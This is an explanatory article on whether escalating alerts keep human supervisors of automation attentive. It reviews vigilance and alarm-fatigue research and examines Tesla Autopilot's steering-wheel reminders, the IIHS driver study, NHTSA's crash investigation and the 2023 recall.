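# Do Escalating Alerts Keep People Attentive to the Automated Systems They Supervise?

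## What escalating alerts are and how to tell whether they work

An escalating alert is a warning that grows stronger when nobody responds to it. Engineers build these alerts into systems that do most of a job automatically but need a person, the supervising operator, to watch and to step in when something fails. A car with partial driving automation, for example, steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. Trains and ships carry similar devices, and cockpits, control rooms and AI coding tools use alarms or prompts for much the same purpose. A typical alert begins as a light or a written message, adds a sound or a vibration after some seconds, and ends with the machine braking, slowing down or calling somebody else.

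Escalating alerts exist because people's attention lapses. It is harder than it looks to tell whether the alerts restore attention, since a person can silence one without taking in anything else.

### Why watching automation is hard

Engineers call this division of labour supervisory control. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012) quotes Thomas Sheridan's definition, in which a computer controls a process through its own sensors and effectors, while one or more people program it from time to time and continuously receive information from it. The people may have almost nothing to do for long stretches. They are needed on the rare occasions when the automation meets something it cannot handle, and they have to notice when that happens.

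Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are bad at watching for rare events. British radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed the blips of German submarines, and missed more as the watch went on, even though they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Research Council volume. Mackworth built a clock test, described in Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face in equal steps, one each second, and occasionally skipped a step. Volunteers had to report the skips, which came 12 times in 20 minutes. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In later experiments, at least half of the loss came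 in the first 15 minutes. This decline in detecting rare events over time is called the vigilance decrement.

Mackworth's variations on his experiment matter as much for alerts as the decline itself. A half-hour break restored performance completely. Waiting for a telephone message while watching the clock made some volunteers worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Telling others in advance that an aircraft would enter a "danger zone," and that they should then expect more signals, had no effect. So an interruption can restore attention where a forewarning cannot, though a single call after an hour of silence is very different from a chime every minute. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes better evidence on repetition, a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which 30-second interruptions every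 five minutes markedly reduced both the loss of detections and the slowing of responses.

Researchers still disagree about what exactly declines. Observers may become less able to tell a signal from the background, demand more evidence before reporting one, or stop attending for short spells. Klein and Feltmate find frequent evidence of growing caution. They warn that a measured loss of sensitivity can be an artifact of lapses or very low false-alarm rates, but they do not rule out a real loss. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still treat the cause as unresolved after more than 75 years. Not everyone shows the effect, and according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, it may be easier to see in group averages than in individuals.

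The dispute matters in practice because an alert can plausibly end a lapse by calling back someone whose eyes or thoughts have wandered, but it has no obvious way to help an operator who is looking at the display and has learned that almost nothing happens there. Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 published studies suggests that this second condition is common. Observers start out expecting too many signals and report fewer as they learn the true rate.

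Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, used the vigilance findings to criticize the design of automated process plants. Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the result and take over when it goes wrong. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch for unlikely faults for more than about half an hour, so the plant needs automatic audible alarms. But somebody must then notice when the alarms fail, and an operator who has seen the automation run well for a long time will not be watching for that either. Taking over is also hard, because manual skill fades without use and good decisions depend on a mental picture of the plant's current state, which takes time to form. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form that picture, but an operator called back by an alarm in an emergency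 does not have that time.

Bainbridge also saw the weakness of forcing operators to pay attention. A classic way to do it was to make them log a steady process's readings, but, Bainbridge wrote, "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

### Prompts, alarms and the steps of an escalation

The log was a paper version of an engagement prompt, which requires the operator to show attention whether or not anything is wrong. Tesla Autopilot's reminders to apply force to the steering wheel are a modern version. Mkrtchyan and colleagues tested a purer version in the laboratory, using a doorbell-like pattern of four chimes to remind people supervising simulated unmanned vehicles to attend to the screen. The chimes followed a fixed schedule, regardless of what the vehicles were doing. A condition alarm, by contrast, signals a fault or danger in the system or its surroundings,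 such as an overheating vessel or a braking car ahead.

Condition alarms and timed prompts differ in what an operator can learn from them. A condition alarm is either true or false, and a true one gives the operator something to look for. A timed prompt gives no information about the road or the plant. Prompts from a driver monitoring system are an intermediate case. The system infers from steering torque or a cabin camera whether the driver is attentive, so its prompts can be wrong about the driver's attention.

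Instead of prompting operators, designers could in theory stage faults for them to find. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection improves when signals come more often, and by 1983 people were often suggesting staged faults. Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to stage failures of the control computer, because operators would stop trusting the computer.

Escalation sequences, whether they begin with a prompt or an alarm, tend to have the same parts:

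- A trigger starts the sequence. A timer runs out, a camera finds the driver's eyes off the road, or a temperature crosses a limit.
- A waiting time gives the operator a chance to answer the mildest form of the alert.
- If no answer comes, the alert gets stronger or reaches another sense, for instance by adding a tone to a light.
- The reset, such as a nudge of the wheel or a button press, stops the sequence and restarts the timer.
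- Without a reset, the system takes a fallback action: it brakes, slows down or calls another person. Some systems add a lockout, which withdraws the automation for a time from an operator who did not answer.

Each of these parts involves a compromise. A long waiting time spares an attentive operator some irritation, but a car at 108 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in ten seconds. Adding a second sense has good support, because somebody who is looking elsewhere cannot see a light. *Collision Warning Design to Mitigate Driver Distraction* (Lee, Hoffman and Hayes, 2004) cites an experiment in which pilots detected 83% of changes in the mode of their cockpit automation from visual alerts and 100% from alerts they could feel. In a discussion of rear-end collision warnings, Horowitz and colleagues considered a sequence from mild to severe and from visual to auditory, because a rare warning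 may startle drivers and they may ignore a frequent one.

The reset is the weakest part of an escalating alert because it limits what the system can detect. Torque on a steering wheel shows that a force is acting on it, but not whether the driver is paying attention. Even when an alarm signals a real fault, people can respond with little thought. Stanton and colleagues, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, cite Zwaga and Veldkamp's observation that when alarms oscillate on and off, industrial operators tend to acknowledge them before working out where they come from. On some panels, an acknowledged alarm then becomes one steady light among others, so the operator can no longer tell from the lights which alarm came last. Stanton (1994), in *Alarm initiated activities*, complained more broadly that industrial alarm systems emphasise detecting a single event over its implications for the operator's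 task.

### Three outcomes that need separate measurement

The easiest things to measure are whether the operator resets the alert sequence, how quickly, and at what stage. The system can record all of this automatically, which makes it a tempting measure of success.

To tell whether an operator is paying attention, researchers need evidence beyond the fact that the operator reset the alert. They can track where the operator looks or test how well the operator detects other events, and they have to keep measuring long enough to see when the effect wears off. The speed of the operator's answer may also help. In Jenkins's experiment, volunteers answered occasional light flashes while also watching for double steps of a clock pointer. On average, they detected the steps best and made the fewest false reports when they were answering the flashes quickly. A fast answer was therefore a sign of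 alertness in that task, and much stronger evidence than the mere fact that someone answered.

Escalating alerts are justified if they help operators handle the next real hazard better. Measuring this requires a comparison with similar operators who received no alerts, or different ones. It also requires separating the operator's actions from the system's. If a car brakes by itself in front of an obstacle, the fallback action should get the credit rather than the driver.

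A driver can respond to every alert and still rarely watch the road. In an invented example, a car prompts its driver once a minute. The driver always nudges the wheel at once, looks at the road for five seconds and goes back to a phone. The logged response rate is 100%, but the driver watches the road only a twelfth of the time. If a stopped truck comes into view at a random moment, there is a one in twelve chance that the driver is watching. The louder alerts, which engineers designed for drivers who don't respond, never start, and each nudge gives the driver another minute without a prompt.

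An operator can start paying attention again and still handle the hazard badly. Bainbridge's point about skill and the mental picture applies here, because a driver who looks up two seconds before an impact may see the truck clearly and steer the wrong way. An operator may also leave a prompt unanswered because they are absorbed in a difficult situation. The rate at which operators answer prompts therefore doesn't prove whether they are attentive.

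### Why responses weaken

People respond less to alerts over time for at least two reasons. One is habituation, in which repeating a signal weakens the response to it, whatever the signal means. Another is the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less because they have learned that the signal is usually wrong. Alarm fatigue is the broader practical term for slower, fewer or less careful responses after many alarms that needed no action, and researchers have measured it particularly in hospitals.

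A new or louder sound might overcome habituation, but it would not make an alert more accurate. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment by Corcoran and colleagues in which abruptly increasing the loudness of the monitored pulses halfway through a watch improved detection for the rest of the session. This gives some support to making alerts stronger, although the listeners were monitoring the pulses themselves, not an alert about them. A timed engagement prompt raises a further difficulty, because operators can correctly learn that it does not predict danger and that a small movement ends it.

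How often an alarm is wrong depends heavily on how rare the danger is. The measure is positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true. If $p$ is the proportion of intervals with danger, $h$ the proportion of dangerous intervals in which the detector sounds, and $f$ the proportion of safe intervals in which it sounds anyway, then

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,f}$$

If danger is present in 1 of every 1,000 intervals, and a detector catches 99% of it with a false-alarm rate of 1%, only about 9% of alerts are true. Out of 100,000 intervals, 100 are dangerous and the detector sounds in 99 of them, but it also sounds in 999 of the 99,900 safe ones. Perfect detection would barely change the share of true alerts. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%. If danger were ten times rarer and the false-alarm rate stayed at 1%, the share would fall below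 1%. An operator who treats such an alarm as probably false is therefore reasoning correctly, but will sometimes be wrong when the danger is real.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, explain why designers accept such odds. Designers set the threshold low so that the alarm misses nothing, which inevitably produces false alarms. Earlier studies found that people tend to respond more slowly or ignore the alarms altogether when fewer than half of them are true. An alarm can also be correct but, like a false one, require no action from the person hearing it. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), on air traffic control, distinguishes unjustified alarms from nuisance alarms, which are correct by the system's settings but continue after the controller has dealt with the problem because the automation has not recognised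 the solution.

False alarms affect how operators behave when no alarm is sounding, as well as how they respond to alarms. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested that trust in a warning system has two dimensions. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define compliance as the tendency to do what an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to take no action as long as no alert sounds. For a perfectly rational operator, false alarms would lower only compliance, and missed dangers would lower only reliance.

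*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people behave that way. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a target centred while they monitored a difficult gauge for failures, meaning readings outside a permitted range. A quarter of them worked without help, and the others had an automated aid that gave a spoken alert when it detected a failure. For one group the aid was perfect. For another it missed 32 of 40 failures. For the last it caught every failure but also gave false alarms on 32 of the 40 trials without one.

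Students with the perfect aid responded to a true alarm in 0.41 seconds on average. Those whose aid missed failures were just as quick, at 0.37 seconds, so the misses had not reduced compliance. Those with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds of students with no aid. The false-alarm group still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, and Dixon and colleagues infer that they were checking the gauge before answering. False alarms also reduced reliance. When this aid stayed silent, the students tracked the target worse than students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they were looking at the gauge when they had no need to. A purely rational account does not predict this unnecessary checking.

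The experiment's groups of about eight were small, and failures occurred on every second trial, far more often than on a quiet night in a control room. That high failure rate makes the result more worrying, though, because false alarms made responses four times slower even when 40 of the 72 alarms (56%) were true.

The terms compliance and reliance also apply to engagement prompts. Compliance is nudging the wheel when prompted. Reliance would mean taking the absence of a prompt as confirmation that one is paying enough attention, even though the absence of a timed prompt shows only that the timer has not run out.

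### Experiments on graded alerts

If people discount alarms that are mostly false, a designer can vary the strength of the alarms. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested likelihood alarm displays, which show how likely it is that something is wrong. Participants did a tracking task while monitoring a numerical display as a secondary task. The graded information helped them divide their attention between the two tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load.

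Wiczorek and colleagues looked at the errors more closely by having 44 students play chemical plant operators. The students calculated orders for chemicals and decided whether to repair containers that the alarm system had flagged. They had five seconds for each repair decision and no evidence other than the alarm. Thirty percent of the containers were faulty. All three versions of the system flagged 68 containers, but one used only red alarms, another used red and yellow, and the third used red, amber and yellow.

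With the single alarm, which was true 43% of the time, students acted on 38 of the 68 alerts. With three colours they acted on all 16 red alarms, 12 of the 18 amber warnings and 1 of the 34 yellow ones. Grading led to fewer wrong decisions, and the three-colour version led to the fewest, but the whole improvement came from fewer needless repairs. Missed faults, the more dangerous error, did not become significantly rarer under either graded system. The yellow warnings were true 18% of the time, so about six of those 34 containers were faulty, and the students let nearly all of them pass. This was sensible in the experiment, where a missed fault and a needless repair each lost two points, but it would be a bad habit in a plant where a missed fault can kill someone. Wiczorek and colleagues also suggest that students may have treated the colours as just two signals, "act" and "ignore", in which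 case a single alarm with a better threshold might have worked as well.

Lee and colleagues came closer to measuring the outcome that matters by ending their experiment with a hazard. Forty drivers in a simulator followed another car for three 15-minute drives while using a voice-operated email system. The car ahead braked 21 times, three of them severely, and only the last severe event required the driver to brake to avoid a crash. Half of the drivers had a single-stage warning that came on only for severe braking, so two of their three warnings were unnecessary. The other half had a graded warning, by sound or by seat vibration, that came on for all 21 events and grew stronger with the severity of the braking.

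Seven drivers crashed with the single-stage warning and three with the graded one, a difference that could easily arise by chance in a sample of 40 ($p = 0.144$). The time remaining before a collision, a finer measure of safety margin, was significantly longer with the graded warning. Averaged over all events, the advantage was tiny, 5.18 seconds against 5.15, but it was substantial in severe braking, where the early stages had given drivers notice of a developing problem. The graded warning also led to less unnecessary braking. Drivers more often just lifted a foot from the accelerator, which does little harm if the danger passes.

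A second experiment asked 20 drivers which warnings they preferred. Lee and colleagues report greater trust in graded alerts, but trust rankings differed more between seat vibration and sound than between graded and single-stage alerts. On a scale where 4 was best, trust averaged 3.06 for graded vibration and 2.75 for single-stage vibration, compared with 2.13 and 2.06 for the two kinds of sound.

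These experiments differ from most escalation sequences in what a stronger signal means. In the simulator a stronger vibration meant that the car ahead was braking harder, and in the chemical plant a red light meant that a fault was more likely. In most escalation sequences, the prompt gets stronger because nobody has answered, so the operator learns nothing more about the road from the third stage than from the first. Such prompts may not bring the benefit of advance information about a hazard. The effect of longer exposure is also uncertain. Lee and colleagues saw no sign that 21 warnings in about an hour of use had dulled drivers' responses, but they cautioned that behaviour after months of use "might be quite different."

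## Tesla Autopilot's steering-wheel reminders

Tesla's Autopilot is a partial driving automation system that combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a speed and a following distance, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. For years Autopilot relied on a single sensor, which measures torque (turning force) on the steering wheel, to check whether the driver was attentive. If the sensor detects no torque for a while, the car starts a series of escalating alerts. The evidence on how people respond to these alerts is unusually good, because researchers filmed a group of new users for a month and the US road safety regulator examined hundreds of crashes.

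### The four phases

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes the sequence of steering-wheel reminders in the 2020 Model 3, running software from 2021 and 2022. The car had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not yet use it to monitor attention.

| Phase | What the driver sees | What the driver hears | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small icon of grey hands on a wheel, a message to apply slight turning force, and a flashing blue light | Nothing | Keeps driving |
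| 2 | The same message, with red hands and a faster flash | One short burst of tone | Keeps driving |
| 3 | The same, with the flash faster still | Two short bursts | Keeps driving |
| 4 | A large icon of red hands and a message that Autosteer is unavailable for the rest of the drive | A continuous tone | Slows down and locks the driver out |

All of this appears on the touchscreen in the middle of the dashboard, which is the car's only display. The driver can reset the sequence by nudging the steering wheel, toggling one of the scroll wheels mounted on it, or pressing the turn-signal or gear stalk. The system treats a scroll-wheel toggle, like steering torque, as a sign that the driver's hands are on the wheel.

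Phase 1 lasts up to about 15 seconds. Phase 2 can last 10 seconds but averaged 3, and phase 3 passes quickly into phase 4. The timing varies with the driver's behaviour and the road, under rules that carmakers do not disclose. In three of the sequences that Mueller and colleagues recorded, the car went directly from phase 1 to phase 4.

The mildest signal therefore gets the most time. At 70 miles per hour a car covers 31.3 metres a second, so a full first phase takes it

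$$31.3\ \text{m/s} \times 15\ \text{s} \approx 470\ \text{m}$$

down the road before any sound reaches a driver who is looking down at a phone.

### What new users learned in a month

Mueller and colleagues work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit research body, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They lent Model 3s to 14 people who had never used partial automation. Twelve were men, and the average age was 39. Each person had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road, then used the car as their own for a month. Cameras recorded the driver's face and seat area, the display and the road ahead. Annotators then coded the video around every alert frame by frame for where the driver looked, how many hands were on the wheel and what else the driver was doing.

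The volunteers drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles. At 70 miles per hour, that is an alert every two and a half to three minutes. Drivers ended 98% of the alerts in the first phase, after three seconds on average. The other 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

| Week | First-phase alerts per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
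|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first-phase alerts rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64% (95% confidence interval: 23% to 83%). The fall is less certain than the rise because there were few escalated alerts. An engineer who looked only at escalated alerts would conclude that drivers were becoming more attentive.

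The video suggests the opposite. From ten seconds before a first-phase alert to ten seconds after it, the share of time that drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points from week 1 to week 4. The share of time they spent looking away from both the road and the display rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving, such as handling a phone, eating or talking to a passenger. The share spent looking at the display fell by 8 points.

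Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned the timing of the alert sequence and found "windows of opportunity" for other activities. Early in the month, drivers tended to disengage for long stretches. Later they disengaged more often but for shorter periods, which set off alerts but ended before the alerts escalated. The researchers had expected something like this because an earlier study found that people develop an internal timer for such reminders after fairly short exposure.

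The evidence for quicker responses is weaker than the study's summary suggests. First-phase alerts got shorter after the first week, by just under half a second, but drivers whose hands were off the wheel took about as long to touch it in week 4 (2.81 seconds) as in week 1 (2.77 seconds). Drivers more clearly became quicker to let go again. In 37% of the coded periods, the driver took both hands off within ten seconds of the alert ending, after 1.6 seconds on average. By week 4, drivers let go about a second sooner than in week 1.

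### Hands, eyes and phones around an alert

Torque is a poor measure even of hand position. Where the video was clear enough to tell, drivers had at least one hand on the wheel at the start of 52% of first-phase alerts, 67% of escalated alerts, and eight of the nine lockouts that annotators could code. These drivers were touching the wheel, as Tesla requires, but not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. The sensor also made the opposite error in 126 cases, when drivers reset the sequence with a knee or another part of the body.

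About half of the prompts appeared when the driver already had a hand on the wheel. This share fell from 80% in week 1 to 43% in week 4. The prompts became more accurate because drivers held the wheel less often.

Mueller and colleagues found that drivers ended 66% of the alerts by nudging the steering wheel, 14% by toggling a scroll wheel and fewer than 1% by pressing a stalk, none of which requires looking at the road. The video did not show what drivers did in the remaining 19%.

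Eye movements are better evidence of whether an alert restores attention. In the ten seconds before a first-phase alert, drivers looked at the road, mirrors or windows for 77% of the time. During the alert this fell to 56%, while glances at the display rose from 12% to 32%. Afterwards drivers looked at the road for 74% of the time. The alert therefore drew their eyes away from the road while it lasted and did not make them more watchful once it ended. The loss was small, about two-thirds of a second of watching during an average three-second alert, but the alert is meant to have the opposite effect. The loss also occurred among drivers who were holding the wheel and looking ahead when the alert began.

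Drivers spent almost as much time on tasks unrelated to driving after an alert as before it. The share was 26% before a first-phase alert and 23% after, and 49% before and 47% after the escalated alerts, which made a noise. The share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell from 62% before an escalated sequence to 45% during it, and rose only to 50% afterward. Usable eye data existed for only 30 escalated sequences, and none of the differences in glances was statistically significant. With so few sequences, a real benefit could have gone undetected, but the figures show no sign of one.

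The share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel fell from 48% before a first-phase alert to 40% during it and 35% afterwards. Some of this drop would probably have happened without the alert. The car issues an alert when the wheel hasn't moved for a while, so drivers are more likely than usual to have their hands off it at that moment, and some would have taken hold again unprompted.

Mueller and colleagues also found that the odds of escalation were 15% lower for each extra 10 percentage points of time drivers spent with two hands on the wheel, and 9% higher for each extra 10 points spent on unrelated activities. Where drivers looked made no significant difference. This would be expected from a system that senses only the wheel, but their model included just 30 escalated sequences and could have missed a moderate effect.

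### Lockouts as a penalty

Only four of the 14 drivers ever let an alert sequence run to its end, and one of them did so 12 times. A lockout disables Autosteer, so the driver must steer for the rest of the trip whether or not they learn anything from it. It is harder to establish whether lockouts also deter drivers from ignoring later alerts.

Mueller and colleagues call the slowdown and lockout effective deterrents of excessive misuse, especially for people prone to long lapses. Thirteen of the 16 lockouts came in the first two weeks and only one in the fourth, and the driver who had 12 of them responded faster over time. In their related survey, regular users of systems like Autopilot found attention reminders only mildly annoying and lockouts much more unpleasant, which gives drivers a reason to respond before phase 4.

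But one driver accounted for three-quarters of the lockouts, incurring the penalty repeatedly within the month. The fall in lockouts also fits the other explanation, that drivers learned how long they could wait before responding. The penalty teaches drivers to respond before the deadline, and by week 4 they were doing so while keeping their hands off the wheel more than before.

Drivers may not take in the lockout message, either. Three of the four drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip. Two of them tried within two seconds at least once, which suggests that they had not read the message or did not understand it. Mueller and colleagues take these attempts as a sign that a slowdown alone would be less effective than a slowdown followed by a lockout, since some drivers would have kept using Autopilot.

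The researchers are optimistic that drivers who learn the limits of a lax alert sequence so quickly can also learn the limits of a strict one. The paper suggests testing alerts that start earlier and escalate faster, with both adjusted to how often a driver has set them off and what the driver does once they stop. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), a summary for the public, Mueller says the reminders are very effective at changing behaviour but that better safeguards are needed to turn that change into attentive driving. David Harkey, the institute's president, says people trained to think that attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do exactly that.

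### How far the study can be trusted

The sample had only 14 drivers, and the number of alerts per driver varied widely (mean 276, standard deviation 381), so a few people supplied much of the data. Glances could not be coded for 1,229 of the 3,786 first-phase alerts and 42 of the 72 escalated ones, often because the driver wore dark glasses or it was night. The gaps at night matter because that is when information about drowsiness would be most useful.

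The annotators coded only the alerts and the seconds around them. Even with no overlap, those periods would total about 25 of the roughly 200 hours of Autopilot driving, assuming the cars averaged 60 miles per hour. The 33-point increase in hands-off time therefore applies to perhaps an eighth of the driving. The study doesn't show how drivers behaved in the long intervals between alerts.

The study's main limitation is that it had no control group. No one drove with Autopilot but without reminders, or with a different kind, so the changes over the month have at least two explanations. Drivers may have learned to exploit the reminders. They may also have relaxed because the car kept steering well, in which case they would have taken their hands off the wheel under any sequence of reminders, and the reminders may even have slowed this change. Mueller and colleagues add that the drivers were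 getting used to a new car at the same time, and that their behaviour might not have settled by the fourth week.

A companion study by IIHS and the AgeLab gives the second explanation some support. Ian Reagan and colleagues followed 29 volunteers for four weeks in a 2017 Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that also requires hands on the wheel. According to IIHS, this study, unlike the Tesla study, compared assisted driving with the same people's unassisted driving on highways. The volunteers were more likely to eat, groom themselves or use electronics with Pilot Assist on, whether they used it often or rarely.

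Volvo updated the software twice during the three years of data collection, so the researchers split the volunteers into three groups. Two groups drove before the update to the attention reminders, and both were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group drove after it and showed no such rise, but only because it was distracted from the start, for more than 30% of the time drivers used the system. Reagan said the team could not be sure that the software explained any difference between the groups. By then, the team had also started enrolling only people who drove a lot on highways. Distraction can evidently grow under quite different reminders, and revising them did not obviously prevent it.

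### Crashes by drivers who had passed the check

Neither study recorded how drivers coped with a real hazard. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gathered evidence on that in its investigation of Autopilot (EA22002), which followed crashes between Teslas and emergency vehicles. According to NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and excluded 489 because the data were too poor, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Thirteen of those 211 crashes were fatal.

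NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 109 of the frontal crashes in which investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible. It was visible for five seconds or more in 59 of them, and for over ten seconds in 19. In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78% did not steer or steered equally late. Yet the drivers had been "fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria".

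In 90 of the 109 crashes, the hazard came into view less than ten seconds before impact. An emergency that short can begin and end during the silent first phase of an alert, or between alerts. Because the reminders are timed from the driver's last nudge of the wheel, they can help in such cases only if they have already made the driver watchful, and the glance data show little evidence of that.

NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining a "weak driver engagement system" with an Autopilot that did a great deal of the driving and was easy to switch on. It also criticized Autopilot for resisting manual steering and switching Autosteer off when the driver persisted, because this could discourage people from taking part in the driving. In the other makers' cars that NHTSA tested, a driver could steer by hand for a moment and the lane centring would then resume by itself.

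Drivers answer a prompt by moving the wheel gently, and a stronger movement cancels Autosteer. NHTSA attributed 111 of the 467 crashes to drivers who had apparently switched off Autosteer without meaning to, while the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of the 55 such cases that investigators studied most closely, the car crashed less than five seconds after the override. NHTSA does not report how many of these drivers were trying to answer a prompt, so a link between the prompts and the crashes is only a possibility. Still, using the same control to answer prompts and to switch off Autosteer looks like a poor design choice.

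Investigators looked only at crashes, so they could not count the drivers who avoided one because of a reminder. NHTSA also could not say with confidence how often cars crash with Autopilot on, because Tesla mostly learns of crashes in which airbags or similar devices go off, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. The phrase "attentive driver" also implies that people who see a hazard will act on it, but in later experiments drivers have crashed with their eyes on the road. The findings show that a driver could pass Tesla's check and still fail to react to a plainly visible obstacle, but not that the reminders were useless or that Autopilot raised the crash rate.

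### The recall and the query that followed

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States. The company accepted in its filing that in certain circumstances Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was an over-the-air software update, and NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars, or 99%, as remedied.

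The update had five parts, which NHTSA listed in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024):

- Drivers could choose to activate Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. With this setting on, an accidental override cancels the cruise control as well as Autosteer, and the car slows noticeably.
- The attentiveness requirements became stricter near traffic lights and similar controls off the highway.
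- The car monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on.
- Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention lost Autopilot for a week.
- In the Model 3 and Model Y, the text of the alert became larger and moved higher on the screen, nearer to the driver's line of sight.

The suspension lasts beyond the trip, unlike the lockout in the 2020 Model 3. A driver incurs it after three or five forced disengagements (strikes), depending on whether the car has a working cabin camera. According to NHTSA's letter, a strike can follow an escalated alert or "frequent warnings for inattention", though other conditions may apply. The drivers whom Mueller and colleagues filmed had learned to respond in the first phase of the alerts, so a penalty for escalation alone would not affect them, but one that counts frequent warnings could if Tesla sets the threshold low enough.

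NHTSA doubted whether the recall had worked, so it opened a follow-up investigation (RQ24009) on 25 April 2024, the day it closed the original one. NHTSA's *RQ24009 Open Resume* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, none with reported injuries. Nine were frontal collisions, six were losses of control on slippery roads and five followed an accidental override. Twenty crashes in about four months across a fleet of this size prove little without mileage figures, which NHTSA asked Tesla to provide.

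NHTSA also tested the warnings on its own track, with the camera obscured in the updated car, and could not find a difference in when they began before and after the update. The finding in its letter covers only that timing, although Associated Press (2024) reported it as no difference between the old and new warnings. The test did not show how much sooner the first reminder came with the camera in view, or whether the larger text helped.

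NHTSA was also concerned that single-pull activation was off by default and that testers could change the setting while driving. Tesla had also altered the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that follows Autopilot's activation, so NHTSA questioned whether the remedy was permanent. In its letter, the agency asked for weekly counts of hands-on-wheel warnings and the date of every strike and suspension on every car. These records would allow a far better test of penalties than data from 16 lockouts.

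NHTSA does not appear to have published a decision by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the query. It also has not publicly confirmed recently that the query is still active, so the query's status is unclear.

### Cameras and sleeping drivers

Tesla has also moved towards monitoring the driver's face. Morris (2023) reported in *Elon Musk is monitoring your yawns and blinks* that in October 2023 Tesla began to roll out a drowsiness warning based on how drivers yawn and blink. The recall remedy then made the number of permitted strikes depend on the camera. A camera can in principle catch a driver who holds the wheel but looks elsewhere, and Ford's BlueCruise bases its alerts on gaze. But the camera needs a clear view of the eyes, which dark glasses can block in cars as well as in research studies.

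The recent reports mostly concern Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable system, which also obeys traffic signals and changes lanes but is still partial automation. Tesla says both systems require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). In December 2025, California's motor vehicle department found that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading in advertising. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its advertising there in February 2026, according to Estado de Minas' *Tesla* (2026), and added "(Supervised)" to the other name.

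In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the US transportation secretary about an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted that year. The same month, the California Highway Patrol stopped a driver it had filmed apparently unconscious at about 96 kilometres per hour with Full Self-Driving on. Ontario police charged another driver in November, after an officer reported that the driver's eyes were closed and both hands were off the wheel, as SlashGear's *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* recounts.

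In the most serious case, on 13 October, a Tesla drove through cones and flares into a closed section of Interstate 80 in California and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The 22-year-old driver told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that nobody had independently confirmed that the system was active at impact.

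Videos and police reports don't show how often drivers fall asleep while using Autopilot, and some clips may be staged. A short clip is also compatible with a working safeguard. The longest alert sequence that Mueller and colleagues recorded lasted 38 seconds, so a driver could be filmed asleep for half a minute before the car took drastic action. A driver who sleeps until the police arrive is harder to explain. Someone who is asleep cannot respond to a prompt on purpose, so either the system did not issue one or it registered something else as a response.

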